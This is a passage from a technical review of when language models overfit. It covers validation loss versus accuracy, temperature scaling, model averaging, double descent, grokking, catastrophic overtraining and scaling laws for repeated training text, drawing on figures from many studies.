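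Soudry and colleagues instead advise ignoring validation loss and watching validation error. On the tables, stopping at the best accuracy often led to a poor test loss, even after scaling. Accuracy depends only on which answer comes first, not on how close the others were, so it is a coarser measure of ranking than the scaled loss. It may still be good enough for a developer who cares only about the number of right answers.

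### Averaging several models

Some of the rise in validation loss comes from randomness in a particular training run, such as its starting weights. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained several language models separately on the same repeated web text and averaged their logits. The averaged model's validation loss was lower than a single model's, reached its minimum later, and rose less late in training. Averaging four models gave a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than training one model of twice the width with the same compute.

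They explain this with a simplified model that uses squared error instead of cross-entropy. The error of an average of E models is

shared error + (error of one model − shared error)/E

The models' shared error comes mainly from the training data they have in common. In the theory, this error stays bounded while the part that differs between models keeps growing, and averaging E models divides that part by E. The exact results hold for a network with as many parameters as training examples, so they help explain the mechanism but don't predict the size of the effect in a language model.

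Unlike temperature scaling, averaging can change which answer a model ranks first. Ranjan and colleagues used a version that takes less compute, averaging the weights of checkpoints from one run, when they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-2 to follow instructions. Between the first and second epochs, perplexity and next-token error got worse for the plain model but improved for the averaged and temperature-scaled version. Overconfidence alone doesn't explain the plain model's results, because its next-token error also rose. When they also averaged the predictions of models from eight separate runs, choosing checkpoints by the adjusted results rather than the unadjusted ones made the gain on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, more than 1.5 times as large.

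### Overfitted language models on benchmarks

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 1 billion unique tokens for 96 epochs. They compared autoregressive models, which predict text from left to right, with diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens in any order. The autoregressive models' validation loss soon started to rise, as expected with so much repetition, but their benchmark accuracy kept improving.

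On multiple-choice benchmarks, the model's answer is the option with the lowest loss, so only the options' relative losses matter. Suppose the loss is 2.0 on the right option and 2.3 on a wrong one, and after more training the losses are 3.0 and 3.8. The model now predicts both options worse, but its preference for the right one has grown from 0.3 to 0.8 nats.

Ni and colleagues measured this directly in a separate run, training a 1-billion-parameter autoregressive model on 1.5 billion unique tokens for 64 epochs. Once the model began to overfit, its loss rose on both right and wrong options, but the gap between the two losses kept widening. They suggest that repetition makes the model excessively confident about certain stretches of text, most of which don't matter to the answer.

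The main experiments are slightly weaker evidence because their training text came from one web corpus and their validation text from another, so some of the rise in validation loss could reflect the difference between the corpora. But the option gap widened whether or not the training and validation text came from the same corpus, so this difference can't be the whole explanation.

The same experiments also show that rising validation loss isn't always harmless. When Ni and colleagues scaled the autoregressive models from 1 to 8 billion parameters on the same data, benchmark results got worse. Someone who watched only one model's accuracy improve might have thought it was training well, even though the smaller model was the better choice.

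They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens, nearly all of them Python code. Its validation loss began to rise early, but its scores on coding benchmarks did not fall until later. This seems to me their most useful result for deciding when to stop training, because it suggests testing the model more often once validation loss starts to rise.

### Hyperfitting

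In an extreme example from *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately overfitted pretrained language models on only 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long. After 20 epochs, the training loss was close to zero and the validation loss was very high.

They then gave each model the first 32 tokens of each of 300 texts from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News, and had it continue them by greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next token). Human raters compared each continuation with the original author's. The table gives the models' perplexity on the 32-token openings, and the percentage of the longer continuations that raters preferred to the original or judged equally good.

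| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Raters' approval before | Raters' approval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 245 | 467 | 4.9% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 34 | 545 | 17.1% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 36 | 389 | 25.6% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 29 | 255 | 34.4% | 52.4% |

Greedy decoding tends to make ordinary language models repeat themselves, and much of the improvement came from less repetition. The usual remedy, picking tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities with some limits, narrowed the difference a good deal. With random picking, the original 8-billion-parameter Llama got 38.5% on the longer texts and the hyperfitted one got 42.9%. On shorter texts, both got about 50%.

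The hyperfitted models predicted held-out text badly because they often put nearly all the probability on one token. On the full texts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave its most likely token an average probability of 74%, up from 48%. A text can usually continue in many acceptable ways, but the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the author's token. When the author chose a different token from the model's most likely one, the loss was very high, even if the model's token would have read just as well.

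Overconfidence can't be the cause of the better writing, though. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens, so greedy decoding would produce the same text at any temperature. The fine-tuning must have changed which tokens ranked first. Carlsson and colleagues hypothesize that training to a very low loss teaches a model to rank acceptable tokens highest. The effect is partly random, since training on the same passages in a different order changed the top-ranked token in about 30% of cases.

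The models mostly did not recite the 2,000 passages. Fewer than 2% of the continuations shared a run of more than ten tokens with the passages, and blocking such copying lowered raters' approval of the 8-billion-parameter Llama only from 42.9% to 41.2%.

The raters judged how well a continuation read, and the study didn't test whether the models had kept their knowledge or their ability to write code. It shows that validation loss can be almost useless for predicting the quality of long text generated with greedy decoding, but not that overfitting makes models better in general.

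### How often loss and task scores disagree

Validation loss is usually a good guide to performance across models that differ in ordinary ways. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared runs of several sizes that used different strategies for stretching limited data. Average accuracy on five benchmarks followed a single curve when plotted against validation loss in bits per byte, regardless of size or strategy. Loss on the correct answers to harder tests, where small models score too close to zero for accuracy to be informative, also followed a single curve.

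Small differences in validation loss are a less reliable guide to accuracy. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight versions of a 150-million-parameter model, seven of which trained on randomly altered text. All seven beat the 41.0% average accuracy of the version trained on unaltered text, but the model with the lowest validation loss came second in accuracy. A difference of 0.05 nats corresponded to only one or two percentage points of accuracy, which is little more than noise for models of that size. Each model was the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so unlike Ni and colleagues' study, this one didn't include models trained far past their minimum.

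Loss can also improve while a particular ability gets worse. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed Pythia 160M, a small language model with public checkpoints, on a task that requires choosing between two names. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the right answer is Mary. Loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Over the same period, accuracy on the task fell below the 50% that guessing would give, then recovered. The model had probably learned to copy a repeated name before it learned when not to. Such a task involves too few tokens to visibly affect the average loss.

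### When the rise matters

A rise in validation loss matters whenever someone relies on the model's probabilities. Suppose the ten answers in the worked example are diagnoses, and a clinic sends a case to a doctor if the model's confidence is below 90%. With the early checkpoint, the doctor sees all ten cases. With the late checkpoint, the doctor sees none, and two patients get a wrong diagnosis with 99% confidence. The late checkpoint is more accurate, but using it this way is much more dangerous because no doctor checks its mistakes. Temperature scaling lowers its confidence to 80%, so the doctor sees every case again, with better suggestions than the early checkpoint gave.

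Guo and colleagues give the similar example of a self-driving car, which should rely on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector is unsure. Probabilities also matter when a developer combines a language model with another system, such as a speech recognizer, and when a program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

Temperature scaling fixes this only if the data used to choose T resemble the data the model will be used on. Calibration tends to get worse when the data change. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that in some recent families of image models, calibration worsened so slowly that the drop in accuracy was probably the bigger problem.

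A rise also matters when the ranking part gets worse, because then the model is giving worse answers. Wrong labels in the training data are a common cause. Ranjan and colleagues trained image classifiers on a version of CIFAR-10 in which people had mislabeled about 40% of the pictures. Test error was lowest around epoch 5, then rose because the network had started to memorize the wrong labels. Temperature scaling couldn't undo this, since it doesn't change any answers. Averaging across checkpoints and training runs undid some of the damage, lowering test error from 46.8% for the best single checkpoints to 42.9%, and the best results came from much later epochs.

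Even text without mistakes has a milder form of the same problem, because the next word in a training passage is only one of several that could have followed. A model that memorizes that word learns little about the language beyond that passage.

Model size also matters, but its effect differed between two studies. Venter and colleagues trained 95 small networks on 5,000 images of handwritten digits, with layers of between 7 and 2,000 units. In the larger networks, accuracy tended to improve after validation loss had passed its minimum. In the smallest ones, accuracy fell as loss rose, as in the textbook account of overfitting. Ni and colleagues found the opposite order among language models, where the largest did worst. A developer therefore can't tell from a model's size alone whether a rising loss is harmless.

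## Is training for longer always better?

Longer training does not always give a better model, and validation loss is an imperfect guide to when it will. In some experiments, the error on new data rose, stayed high for a long time and then fell to its lowest point, so a developer who stopped at the first rise would have missed the best model. In others, the base model improved until the end of pretraining, but the final checkpoint did worse after fine-tuning than an earlier one. The late improvements appeared mostly in small networks trained on the same data many times. The damage from extra pretraining is clearest in language models with about a billion parameters or fewer and thousands of training tokens for each parameter.

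### Double descent

Double descent is a test-error curve that falls, rises to a peak and falls again as a model gets bigger or trains for longer. During the rise, the model makes more mistakes, unlike in the previous section's examples, where validation loss often rose while accuracy kept improving.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, ranging from very narrow to standard width. They trained each one on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without weight decay, and deliberately mislabeled about 15% of the training pictures. As the networks got wider, test error fell, rose, and then fell again. It peaked at the interpolation threshold, where a network can only just fit all its training examples.

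Polynomials show why this point is so bad. Only one curve with ten coefficients passes through ten points, so if one point is slightly wrong, the whole curve has to bend to reach it. With a thousand coefficients, infinitely many curves pass through the same ten points, and training can settle on a smooth one. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a blog post by a member of the team, gives an example in which a polynomial of degree 1,000 fitted by gradient descent passed through every training point and still stayed close to the true curve. Nakkiran and colleagues think something similar happens in neural networks. They found that averaging several networks helped a lot near the peak, as one would expect if each network were distorted in a different way.

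Training time matters because a longer run can fit more examples. Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches almost zero training error, and they expect trouble when this number is close to the size of the training set. A long run can therefore pass through the danger zone without any change to the network:

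| Size of network | Test error as training continues |
|---|---|
| Too small to fit the training set | Keeps falling |
| Only just able to fit it | Falls, then rises, so stopping early is best |
| Much larger | Falls, rises, then falls again |

In some settings, such as one with 10% wrong labels, the large network's final error was lower than its first minimum. The rule is hard to use for planning, though, because the paper that proposed it gives no principled way to decide how close to zero the training error must be (it uses 10%) or how wide the danger zone is.

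Extra data can also hurt, because it takes a larger model to fit a larger training set. A model well past the threshold for fitting the smaller set can be right at the threshold for the larger one. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this in German-to-English translation, where some models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than models of the same size did with 4,000.

### Wrong labels and regularization

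Wrong labels make the peak much bigger. When Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, test error only flattened out near the threshold, and a peak appeared as they added wrong labels. But the same networks showed a peak on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, even with no labels changed. The researchers think wrong labels make the data harder for a given kind of model to represent, and they expect any serious mismatch between model and data to have the same effect.

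Their main experiments used little or no explicit regularization, meaning methods such as weight decay that hold the parameters back. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, tested whether the peak survives when someone tunes the regularization properly. They studied ridge regression, which fits a linear model while adding a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. If the inputs are independent and equally spread, the best penalty is

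λ = d × σ² / (size of the true weights)²

Here d is the number of inputs and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In their example, d is 500, σ is 0.5 and the true weights have size 1, so the best λ is 125 for any number of examples. Without a penalty, adding examples makes the error worse over part of the range. They proved that with the best penalty, more data never raises the expected test error, and that in a closely related model, increasing the model's size never raises it either. Convolutional image networks behaved the same way in their experiments. But the proof depends on its assumptions. They found an unusual data distribution, with noise that differs from input to input, where more data can hurt even with the best penalty.

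Double descent is therefore weaker evidence for very long training than it first seems. Training past the peak is one way to avoid it, but tuning weight decay or stopping before the peak often takes less compute. The 2019 experiments often showed no peak when the team stopped each run at its best point, although CIFAR-100 was an exception. The effect also occurs outside neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) demonstrates it in a linear model and traces it back to some three decades before the work that popularized the name.

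The theory predicts no peak for a language model that goes through its text once. Such a model never gets near zero error on trillions of tokens, so it stays well short of the threshold, where more size and more training both help. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that scaling studies of language models generally don't show double descent, and suggests early stopping and the usual training method as reasons. With heavy repetition, a second descent is possible in principle, but the one clear test showed none. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, the model trained on unaltered text had its lowest validation loss, 4.015, at epoch 16, and the loss rose from there until the run ended at epoch 100. The loss might have fallen again in a longer run, but the curve showed no sign of it.

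### Grokking

Grokking is a sudden improvement on new data long after a network has fitted its training data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported it in a small Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with about 400,000 parameters. The network's task was to fill in the missing entries of tables for operations such as division modulo 97, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 96. Each number was represented as an unrelated symbol, so the input didn't show which numbers were larger or closer together.

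The division table has 9,312 entries, and the network trained on a random half of them. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, its accuracy stayed close to the 1% expected from guessing until around step 100,000, and became almost perfect only near step 1,000,000. Each pass through the training data took about nine steps, so the network had by then seen the same data over 100,000 times.

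Validation loss rose after the network had memorized the half of the table it was trained on, and fell again only much later, so early stopping would have missed the improvement. To see it, a developer would have needed to train for about a thousand times longer than it took to fit the training data.

Longer training doesn't always lead to generalization. For one of the operations, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalize within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. Early in training, a developer could not have distinguished this run from the division run by looking at validation accuracy. Some networks that do grok lose their high test accuracy if training continues for much longer.

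The delay in this experiment was unusually long for two reasons. Power and colleagues switched off weight decay in the million-step run to show how late the improvement can come. They also found long delays mainly when the training set was close to the smallest one that worked at all. In a related task, when they trained on about 25 to 30% of the table, removing one more percentage point of the table increased the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. At that rate, a model trained on 25% of the table would take roughly five to eight times as long to generalize as one trained on 30%. With more data, training and validation accuracy rose closer together.

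### Why the jump comes so late

In most explanations, the network can get the training examples right either by memorizing each answer or by learning the rule. Memorizing is quicker at first, so the network does that early in the run. But it needs larger weights to memorize more examples, while the weights needed for the rule stay the same size however many examples there are. Once the training loss is close to zero, its gradient barely changes the weights, and weight decay slowly moves the network toward the solution with smaller weights.

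This account explains why weight decay and more data both help. Power and colleagues' network needed less than half as much data with weight decay as with most of the other changes they tried. *Omnigrok* explains the effects of data size and weight decay with a similar idea, based on the size of the weights. Its experiments produced grokking on images, language and molecules, though sometimes less dramatically. But weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the million-step run had none. A slow drift like the one Soudry and colleagues proved for linear classifiers might account for such cases.

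*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats the delay as a race between memorization and generalization. On arithmetic modulo a prime, the range of network sizes that consistently grokked narrowed as the prime grew. For the primes 193, 197 and 199, no network size tested showed a delay in all ten runs. Long delays may therefore be partly a result of using very small tasks.

### Does grokking happen in large language models?

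Grokking in its original form requires a model to fit its training set early and then keep training on it repeatedly, which does not happen in a one-pass pretraining run. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) makes this point and adds that web text mixes many sources and includes repeated and contaminated pages, so a model may reach a stable loss on some of its data before it has trained on the rest. The paper therefore redefines grokking and proposes a way to monitor it without a test set.

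Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked for delayed generalization in how a language model learns grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, where only one sentence is grammatical, and found the shortest phrase in each pair that shows the difference. They then compared the model's progress with its exposure to such phrases in pretraining. On all five grammatical phenomena they report, the model generalized only after a delay, and its internal representation of the grammatical distinction changed over the same period.

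They call this an analogue of grokking, which seems accurate. It suggests that a language model can learn particular examples of a skill well before it learns the general pattern, which is a reason to test skills separately during a run. But this differs from a whole model recovering after its validation loss has risen for a long time, which nobody seems to have shown in large-scale pretraining. Grokking is therefore a poor argument for continuing a large run that has clearly started to overfit.

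### Catastrophic overtraining

Training a small language model far past the compute-optimal point can make it worse after a later modification such as fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that this happens beyond some number of pretraining tokens, and they call it catastrophic overtraining.

They used models whose developers had published checkpoints from many stages of pretraining, including OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, using one of two datasets. For each checkpoint, they tried several learning rates and kept the one that gave the best instruction following. They then tested the fine-tuned models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instruction following, and on ten standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

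Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B kept improving up to its final checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences, the final checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the checkpoint at 2.3 trillion tokens, and about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks. Overall, it was about as good as the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining brought no gain that lasted through fine-tuning.

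The damage was less uniform when the model was trained to answer questions about images. More pretraining kept improving its score on the new task, but also made it lose more of its old abilities. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the drop was large enough that checkpoints with more pretraining were worse overall.

Springer and colleagues didn't find the effect in the larger OLMo-7B, which went up to the same 3 trillion tokens. One possible reason is that the larger model had far fewer tokens for each parameter:

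| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Worse after fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | over 2.5 trillion | over 2,500 | Yes |
| OLMo-7B | up to 3 trillion | up to about 430 | No |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 trillion | about 1,900 | Not in the study |

If the problem depends on the ratio of pretraining tokens to parameters, it would appear in a model with 7 billion parameters after about 17 trillion tokens. But nobody has established that it does, and the team left open whether OLMo-7B would show it with more pretraining.

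### Fragile parameters

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They then added random noise to the parameters and measured how much worse the models predicted web text. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pretraining. The gain from extra pretraining outweighed this added damage at first but not later, so the perplexity of the noisy models fell and then rose.

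Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. A lower learning rate changes the parameters less and so does less damage, but the model often learns the new task less well. Even with the learning rate tuned for the new task, some of the longest-pretrained models ended up worse at predicting web text and, on two of the classification tasks, worse at the new task too.

They also proved that this happens in a simple linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. If a feature has strength s, learning it lowers the loss by s². But random noise in the parameters now disturbs that feature too, which adds c × s to the loss, where c depends on the amount of noise. The net change is

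change in noisy model's loss = (c − s) × s

With c at 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the noisy model's loss by 3. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 lowers the base model's loss by 0.09 but raises the noisy model's loss by 0.06. Only weak features remain late in pretraining, so further training improves the base model slightly while making the noisy model worse. Real language models are not linear, but the example shows how both can happen at once.

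*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found independent signs of this fragility. Longer pretraining made small image models more stable in later training, but it could make OLMo less stable during fine-tuning on school mathematics problems.

### Too many tokens or too low a learning rate?

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run, and developers usually lower the learning rate as a run goes on. The later checkpoints had therefore been trained on more tokens and had reached a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this as a confounding factor. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the learning rate causes much of the damage.

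Their argument rests on sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move away from their current values. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximation for small movements:

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in that direction)

If pretraining doubles the curvature, the same fine-tuning does twice the damage. In ordinary gradient descent, the largest curvature tends to rise until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate. It tends to level off there because steps at that learning rate are too big for sharper regions and carry the parameters out of them. Halving the learning rate therefore lets the largest curvature roughly double.

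Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness in checkpoints of five language models by adding noise and measuring how much the predictions changed. For two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, the learning rate was constant for most of pretraining and fell at the end. Their sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate started to fall. In SmolLM3, the amount of ability lost in fine-tuning also jumped at that point. This is good evidence that sharpness doesn't depend only on the number of training tokens, since the models trained on many tokens during the constant phase without getting sharper. Rofin and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational, and most of their experiments used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

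In the small-model experiments by Springer and colleagues, every run ended at a learning rate of zero, and the longer runs were more fragile. The longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates. It seems likely that low learning rates cause much of the fragility and that more training under them makes it worse, but the experiments so far don't cleanly separate the two effects.

### Remedies

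Watts and colleagues tried to prevent the fragility during pretraining. Their main method, sharpness-aware minimization, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the update there, and applies it to the original parameters. This favors regions where the loss stays low when the parameters change slightly, but it roughly doubles the computation per training step.

Watts and colleagues compared the sharpness-aware method with AdamW, the usual optimizer, in models with 20 to 150 million parameters. In one test, they pretrained a 60-million-parameter model on 192 billion tokens with each optimizer, then fine-tuned it on code. At the same loss on the code, pretraining loss had risen by about 0.1 with the sharpness-aware method and 0.5 with AdamW. Before fine-tuning, the sharpness-aware models had similar or slightly worse validation loss, so a developer choosing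 by validation loss would usually have picked the model that fine-tuning damaged more. The sharpness-aware method kept its advantage when the checkpoints compared had equal pretraining loss, so slower training doesn't explain the result.

To try the method on a larger model with little extra compute, they took OLMo-2-1B after 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion, just over 1% more. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the sharpness-aware version lost 31% less of its benchmark performance than a version given the same extra training with AdamW. It lost 40% less after compression to 4 bits per parameter, which developers do to make models cheaper to run. In the small models, the gains were smallest for fine-tuning on instructions, where the original problem was most obvious.

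Adjusting the learning rate takes less compute. Watts and colleagues lowered the learning rate only in the last part of pretraining. Validation loss was best when that part was 20% of the run, but the model was best after fine-tuning when it was 5%, the shortest they tried. A higher peak learning rate also improved the fine-tuned model, even when it made the base model worse.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found a similar conflict with weight decay. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters and measured how well each learned new tasks in fine-tuning. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual weight decay of 0.1 gave a lower validation loss than 0.3 or 1.0, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. The conflict did not appear in their 4-billion-parameter model,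 where a weight decay of 1.0 gave both the lowest validation loss and the best results after fine-tuning.

Developers can also change the fine-tuning instead. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints and saw the same decline with ordinary fine-tuning. They then tried switching gradually, with the loss

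(1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × fine-tuning loss

where α rises from 0 to 1 early in fine-tuning. With this method the performance of later checkpoints held steady or improved, and the single best result on one instruction dataset came from the final checkpoint. Mixing in a fixed share of pretraining text throughout also helped. The final checkpoint was therefore not permanently damaged, and much of the loss came from the sudden change of data. The method needs access to the pretraining text, though, which people who fine-tune someone else's model often don't have.

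The simpler advice from Rofin and colleagues is to use the lowest fine-tuning learning rate that still teaches the new task properly. In four models with about 1 billion parameters each, lower rates preserved more of the old abilities at the same training loss. The researchers did not compare the models' performance on new examples of the fine-tuning task, so this result doesn't show how low the rate can go.

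### Deciding whether to continue a run

A falling validation loss on good held-out text means that the base model is still learning to predict that text, but the improvement may not be worth the extra compute or last through fine-tuning. With the Chinchilla constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, going from 2.3 to 3 trillion tokens lowers the predicted loss of a 1-billion-parameter model by only about 0.006 nats, for 30% more compute. This estimate is rough because the model is so far from the compute-optimal ratio, but a gain that small is easy to lose in fine-tuning. A developer of a heavily overtrained model can check whether the extra training helped by fine-tuning several recent checkpoints on the intended data and comparing the results. For a model at 20 or 40 tokens per parameter, the published evidence gives little reason to worry.

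A loss may be flat because the model is near the limit for its size, or because the learning rate is too high for it to settle. Guo and colleagues' image network improved sharply when they cut the learning rate, so a flat curve before a planned cut is a poor reason to stop. On a small task with an exact rule, the network may be about to grok, and a few short runs with more weight decay or more data are a better test of this than training a thousand times longer.

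The right response to a rising validation loss depends on whether the run repeats its data. If the run is making a single pass over new text, overfitting is an unlikely cause, and the developer should look for an unstable learning rate, a software error or a change in the training data. If the run is repeating a small dataset, the model is probably overfitting, though its accuracy may still be improving. The developer can keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and continue for a while, testing on the tasks that matter. Double descent and grokking show that the error can fall again, but they give no way to tell in advance whether it will or how many more epochs it would take.

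## How many times can the same text be used before a model overfits?

At about 20 training tokens per parameter, a language model can train on the same text about four times and perform almost as well as if all the text had been new. Models with more tokens per parameter can repeat their text more times. Past that limit, each extra epoch improves the model less, and eventually the validation loss rises. In published experiments, the loss reached its minimum after anywhere from fewer than 3 to more than 50 epochs, depending on model size, corpus size, the kind of text and the training recipe.

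### Why developers repeat text

Computing power is growing much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute spent on pretraining grows fourfold a year, while web text grows 3% a year. Under the Chinchilla law, a developer with four times the compute wants about twice the text. After five years, the developer would want about 32 times as much text, but the web would have grown by only 16%.

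Some developers have already run short of text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues point out in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that filtering leaves only around 100 million tokens of web text in languages such as Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 5 million parameters. Developers of large English models also repeat their best documents several times within a bigger corpus, though repeating a small part of a corpus has different effects from repeating all of it.

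### Discounting repeated tokens

Muennighoff's team trained more than 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters, to measure how repeated training text affects performance. They compared models of the same size trained on the same total number of tokens, some with only new text and some with repeated text. The largest model's validation loss was only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. They found no meaningful difference in loss or task scores for up to four epochs. Further epochs on a fixed corpus still helped, but the gains were small after about 16.

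To predict this, they replaced the token count in the Chinchilla law with a smaller number of effective tokens:

effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra epochs after the first, and R* is a fitted constant, about 15.4. For a corpus of 1 billion tokens, the formula gives:

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|
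| 1 | 1 billion | 1.0 billion |
| 4 | 4 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 16 | 16 billion | 10.6 billion |
| 100 | 100 billion | 16.4 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 trillion | 16.4 billion |

The number of effective tokens never falls as the text is repeated, and in the Chinchilla law more tokens always mean a lower loss. The formula can therefore predict that the loss stops improving, but not that it rises. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge this. Before fitting the constants, they removed the runs that repetition had visibly harmed, and they report that the formula greatly underestimated the loss of a run with 44 epochs. They argue that predicting how far the loss would rise isn't very useful, because a developer would stop once it flattened anyway. This is reasonable for someone who watches the validation loss during a run, but it doesn't help someone who uses the formula beforehand to choose the size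 of the model and the number of epochs.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, show that the problem cannot be solved by any discount that values a repeated token at between zero and one new token. Under such a discount, repeating text could never produce a higher loss than a single epoch. Yet of the 80 repeated runs they could compare with a single epoch on the same text, 21 ended with a higher loss.

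### A penalty for repetition

Lovelace and colleagues count repeated tokens at full value and add a separate penalty. The simplest version of their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla law for a model with N parameters, counting repeated text as new. The penalty, which has a fitted constant P, grows with each extra epoch and with model size, and shrinks as the corpus grows.

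Take a model with 200 million parameters and a corpus of 1 billion unique tokens. With their constants for ordinary weight decay (B = 4,964, β = 0.4274 and P = 0.02305), the two terms that depend on the number of epochs are, in nats per token:

| Epochs | Data term | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0 | 0.707 |
| 4 | 0.391 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| 16 | 0.216 | 0.069 | 0.285 |
| 32 | 0.161 | 0.143 | 0.304 |

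The first few epochs lower the data term far more than they raise the penalty. The sum is lowest at about 19 epochs and then rises, as validation loss does in real runs. Their longest run had 16 epochs, so the last row is an extrapolation. They also fitted a four-constant version, in which the penalty grows faster than the number of epochs. Its minimum for this example is at about 12 epochs.

The simplest version of the penalty explained 95% of the variation in loss among their repeated runs, and the four-constant version explained 99%, compared with 58% for the effective-token formula. The penalty also fitted the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues better than the formula they had designed for those runs.

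A law can fit finished runs well and still give bad advice about new ones. Lovelace and colleagues therefore used each law to choose a model size and a number of epochs for the same corpus and compute budget, then trained the chosen models. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the results were:

| Law used to choose | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
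| Effective tokens and parameters | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Penalty, four constants | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The gap between the best and worst perplexity is equivalent to about 0.14 nats of loss. The penalty law also gave the best model in the other two settings tested. With the same corpus and half the compute, its advantage was small. Perplexity was 18.48 for the penalty law's choice, 18.65 for the effective-token formula's and 18.95 for Chinchilla's. Doubling the compute thus made the models chosen with the two older laws worse, because much of it went into repeating the text too often.

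Muennighoff and colleagues had advised nearly the opposite, increasing the number of epochs slightly faster than the number of parameters. Lovelace and colleagues trace the difference to the constants. Muennighoff's team had used constants fitted to the original Chinchilla runs, which explained only 71% of the variation in the team's own single-epoch runs. Constants fitted to those single-epoch runs explained 99%, and with them the effective-token formula also favored larger models and fewer epochs. But Muennighoff's team had also tested its advice. On 25 billion unique tokens, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law recommended reached a lower loss, and fitting new constants doesn't change that measurement. The best split of compute between parameters and epochs may be different for a corpus 50 times larger.

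### What a repeated token is worth

Chai and Xiong trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters on web text, for 1 to 16 epochs and with 5 to 300 tokens per parameter. They compared each run that repeated text with two others. One used the same number of tokens, all of them new, so a developer who could get more text can see how much worse repeated text is. The other used the same text for a single epoch, so a developer who can't get more can see how much the repeats help.

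The cost depended on one quantity, which they call z:

z = (epochs − 1) × N/U

excess loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte

This z is the same combination that Lovelace and colleagues multiply by P. In both studies, N includes the embeddings, the table of parameters that turns each token into a list of numbers.

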